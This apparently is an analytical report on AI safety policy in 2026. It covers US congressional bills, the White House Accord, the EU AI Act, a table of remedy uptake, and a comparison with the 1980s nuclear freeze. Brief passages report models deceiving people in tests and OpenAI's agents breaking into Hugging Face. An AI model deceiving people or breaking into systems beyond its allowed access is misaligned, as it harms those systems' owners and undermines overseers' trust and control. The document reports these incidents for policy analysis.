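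The definition is broader than the bill's title suggests. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most writers would call a system that only matched people artificial general intelligence, and a court might find that some models already on sale meet the bill's definition. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, including deceiving people, which researchers have already seen models do in tests.

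In Congress, the advocates' disagreement shows most plainly over the bill to ban artificial superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies supported it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present path. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which also warns about superintelligence, did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, so he seems to object more to the method than to restraint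 itself. Casar acknowledged that others objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, which is close to Scott Alexander's complaint about stopping alone.

Neither this bill nor Sanders's earlier one to halt data centre construction has become law. Cappelletti thought the superintelligence ban was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

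Several weaker bills are also stuck:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers that include loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally, and the two pressed their leaders for a vote (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.
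- Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill failed on a Republican objection. Two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate, as Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, records.

The Senate came closest to serious legislation in September. On the 10th, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a draft would have given AI companies a duty of care and let officials block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws. The draft would have put much of what Newsom had vetoed into federal law. By the 29th the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, told Everett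 and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties still did not agree and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections.

Legislators in other countries have mostly made statements rather than passed laws. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had joined ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, though some of them might not vote for such rules.

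### How governments answered the calls for pacing

In their July letter, the employees asked governments for help in slowing down, and Amodei did the same in his September essay. House Speaker Mike Johnson refused. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he said that the companies could slow down on their own if they liked, but that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because America would lose its edge to China. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

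Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. In his answer, Johnson conflated pacing with a halt, as critics of the 2023 extinction statement had done, though neither was in the statement. Retiring Republican senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write its own rules first, some of which Congress could later put into law.

In the two months before the July letter, Nolan reports, the American administration restricted several frontier model releases "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These restrictions applied to release, not training, and officials imposed them on security grounds rather than in response to AI risk advocates. Still, they make it hard to say that this government will never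 hold a model back. It is more willing to do so case by case, at its own discretion, than under a law that would bind both it and the companies.

Some Chinese officials sounded less dismissive of the calls than their foreign ministry. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned around the same time that AI could threaten the Communist Party through cyberattacks, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. His warning is some evidence that Beijing also worries about control, though he may have been thinking more of the Party's control than of control over AI. Xi told a summit of the BRICS countries that China wanted to build a shared digital cloud platform for developing AI. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards" when Xi visited Washington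 later that month.

In Britain, King Charles planned to bring AI executives and officials together to discuss principles for responsible development. White adds that Anthropic had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. Such testing is voluntary in Britain.

The European Union passed its AI Act before the 2026 calls. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026, and it can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This is close to the power to block models that Amodei wants for the United States. But the Act covers models on the European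 market, so it gives the Commission little control over how fast a company trains new ones in California.

### Uptake so far

Policy uptake means that a government has put a remedy into law, regulation or a formal commitment. By early December 2026, uptake varied widely among the eight remedies described earlier.

| Remedy | What governments had adopted | Could a company be punished for ignoring it? |
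|---|---|---|
| International prohibition | Nothing, though a ban was before the US Congress | No |
| Slowdown by agreement with China | Nothing | No |
| Pacing by law and company agreement | No pacing law, but US officials delayed some releases in mid-2026 | Only case by case |
| Conditional company commitments | Promises by 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and California's duty to follow a published framework | In California, yes, but the company writes the framework |
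| Disclosure, testing and audit | SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the EU's AI Act, plus the White House Accord | Yes, except under the accord |
| Alignment research first | Some public funding, for example through the UK AI Security Institute | Does not apply |
| Keeping careful developers or democracies ahead | US controls on chip exports since 2022, though Trump relaxed them for some chips in December 2025 | Yes |
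| Defensive acceleration | Public work on cybersecurity and pandemics, mostly for other reasons | Rarely |

The Seoul commitments are the closest any government has come to endorsing a conditional pause. At a meeting that Britain and South Korea organised, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. No government has enforced this promise. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Nolan reports, several outside safety experts thought the company might have crossed the "critical" level at which its own policy promises a pause in development. OpenAI did not confirm that it had.

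Governments have most fully adopted two remedies, disclosure and staying ahead. AI risk advocates can take some credit for disclosure. The US government had its own reasons for wanting to stay ahead, and would probably have restricted chips even if nobody had warned about extinction.

### Why disclosure passed and pauses did not

A disclosure rule costs companies and the state less than a pause, worries fewer people about China, and offends fewer advocates. Several explanations therefore predict that disclosure rules will be adopted more readily than pauses, and the most useful cases for testing these explanations are those in which their predictions differ.

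**Division among advocates** may partly explain which remedies became law. Nearly every AI risk advocate accepts disclosure, including those who want a ban and those who want to work at Anthropic, and they disagree about a pause. Legislators therefore hear from more people who want disclosure than who want a pause. But SB 1047 failed despite unusually broad support among advocates, while SB 53, which had the same supporters but required less, passed. Division could still matter if it leads skilled lobbyists to work on remedies that already look winnable. The groups with lawyers and contacts in state capitals have mostly worked on disclosure and audits, so nobody knows what a pause bill would achieve with equal effort behind it.

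Industry lobbying fits California's record better. The companies fought SB 1047, the governor vetoed it, and a version they could accept became law. Newsom may also have agreed with them, and we can't reliably infer his private reasons from his veto message.

Election spending came too late to explain the veto. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Hochul cut the bill down a few months later. She may have been responding to pressure, or she may have simply wanted to match California, since her version was roughly what Newsom had signed in September. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports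 candidates who want AI safeguards.

Lobbying alone does not easily explain what happened in September 2026. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX all supported slowing down in some form, and Trump and Johnson still refused. Industry opposition had probably weakened, but it had not disappeared. Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent evaluators but also wanted to "accelerate and spread" AI's benefits. The companies that wanted pacing had not agreed on a bill.

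Competition with China is the reason American leaders give most often, and it helps explain why some remedies were adopted and others were not. A company can publish its safety framework without falling behind a Chinese rival, but it may fall behind if it stops training. Competition does not explain why the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme is stuck, since testing models would hardly slow anyone down, or why Washington held back Anthropic's models for weeks. Officials may sincerely fear losing the race and also find that fear convenient when they don't want to regulate.

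**Cost to government** also tends to be lower for the remedies that were adopted. California needs an office to receive reports, while Sanders and Casar need a new cabinet department and the draft treaty needs inspectors in several countries. The Illinois audits and the White House Accord leave most of the work to private auditors. But Congress has passed neither a modest testing programme nor a kill-switch rule, though both are cheap by federal standards, so low cost seems to help but not to be enough on its own.

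**The timing of incidents** explains less than one might expect about which remedies became law. Newsom and Hochul signed their laws in 2025, before the break-ins of 2026. Illinois's legislature normally finishes its work by the end of May, so it had almost certainly passed SB 315 before the Hugging Face incident became known. Letters, hearings, bills and the accord followed that incident, but Congress passed no new law, partly because it had little time left. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the time to act before the midterm elections had nearly run out by 16 September, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, also blamed the tight schedule. A few months is too short a period to conclude that the incident had no effect on legislation.

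Some of the apparent preference for disclosure laws over pauses may come from the difference between state legislatures and Congress. A state can make companies that do business there publish documents, but it cannot negotiate with China, and a company could move a forbidden training run to Texas or Arizona. A pause therefore needs at least a national government. The disclosure laws came from California, New York and Illinois, where one party controls the government and legislatures pass hundreds of laws a year. The stronger demands have gone to Congress, which has passed hardly any AI safety legislation, weak or strong.

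The cases suggest that how much advocates asked for and where they asked for it mattered more than their disagreements with each other. The evidence is limited to three state laws, one veto and a Congress that has mostly done nothing, and a single governor with different views could have changed much of it.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s is a good test of the idea that pause proposals fail for lack of unity. It had one simple demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with no set end date. About a million people marched for nuclear disarmament in New York in June 1982. That year voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum, and polls put support at around 70%.

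Congress never enacted a nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. The version that passed included a condition that could end the freeze if weapons reductions did not follow. The resolution would not have bound President Ronald Reagan, and the Senate set it aside that October by 58 votes to 40. Reagan argued that a freeze would preserve a Soviet advantage. In 1984 he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

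News coverage may have played a part. Entman and Rojecki (1993) use the case in *Freezing out the public* to examine how the media help keep the public quiet when a policy goes against a stable majority opinion.

The freeze, a popular and simple demand, failed at the point where it would have bound a president who thought his country was in a race. The movement was also less united than its slogan suggested, since the peace groups whose disputes Benford recorded in Austin belonged to the same wave of protest. The sociologist David Meyer writes in *How to Save the World* that large movements always contain people with different demands, and even vastly different ideas of what the shared demand means. A common slogan can hide such divisions, and the freeze got as far as it did without resolving them.

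David Meyer credits the freeze movement with pushing Reagan to call nuclear war unwinnable and with helping to bring his administration back to arms control. In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, which for those weapons went further than a freeze. But in the meantime military spending rose, NATO put new missiles into Europe and the marches shrank. By Meyer's account, people stop protesting when officials appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it. Officials seldom admit that protesters influenced them, and effects can take years to appear, so in 1984 almost anyone would have judged the freeze a clear defeat.

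AI risk advocates may be at a similar point. The White House Accord gives worried voters a reason to think somebody is in charge, and advocates who welcome its audits may find it harder to recruit people for anything stronger. Advocates who denounce it risk losing a concession they spent years asking for. David Meyer advises movements to claim modest gains as victories and keep organising through the quiet years that follow. A professional lobbying group can follow this advice more easily than a volunteer network like PauseAI.

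In 1963, after years of protest against fallout, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The governments then moved their tests underground and conducted more of them. Similarly, a frontier developer could obey every state law described here and keep every promise in the accord while training new models faster than it does now.
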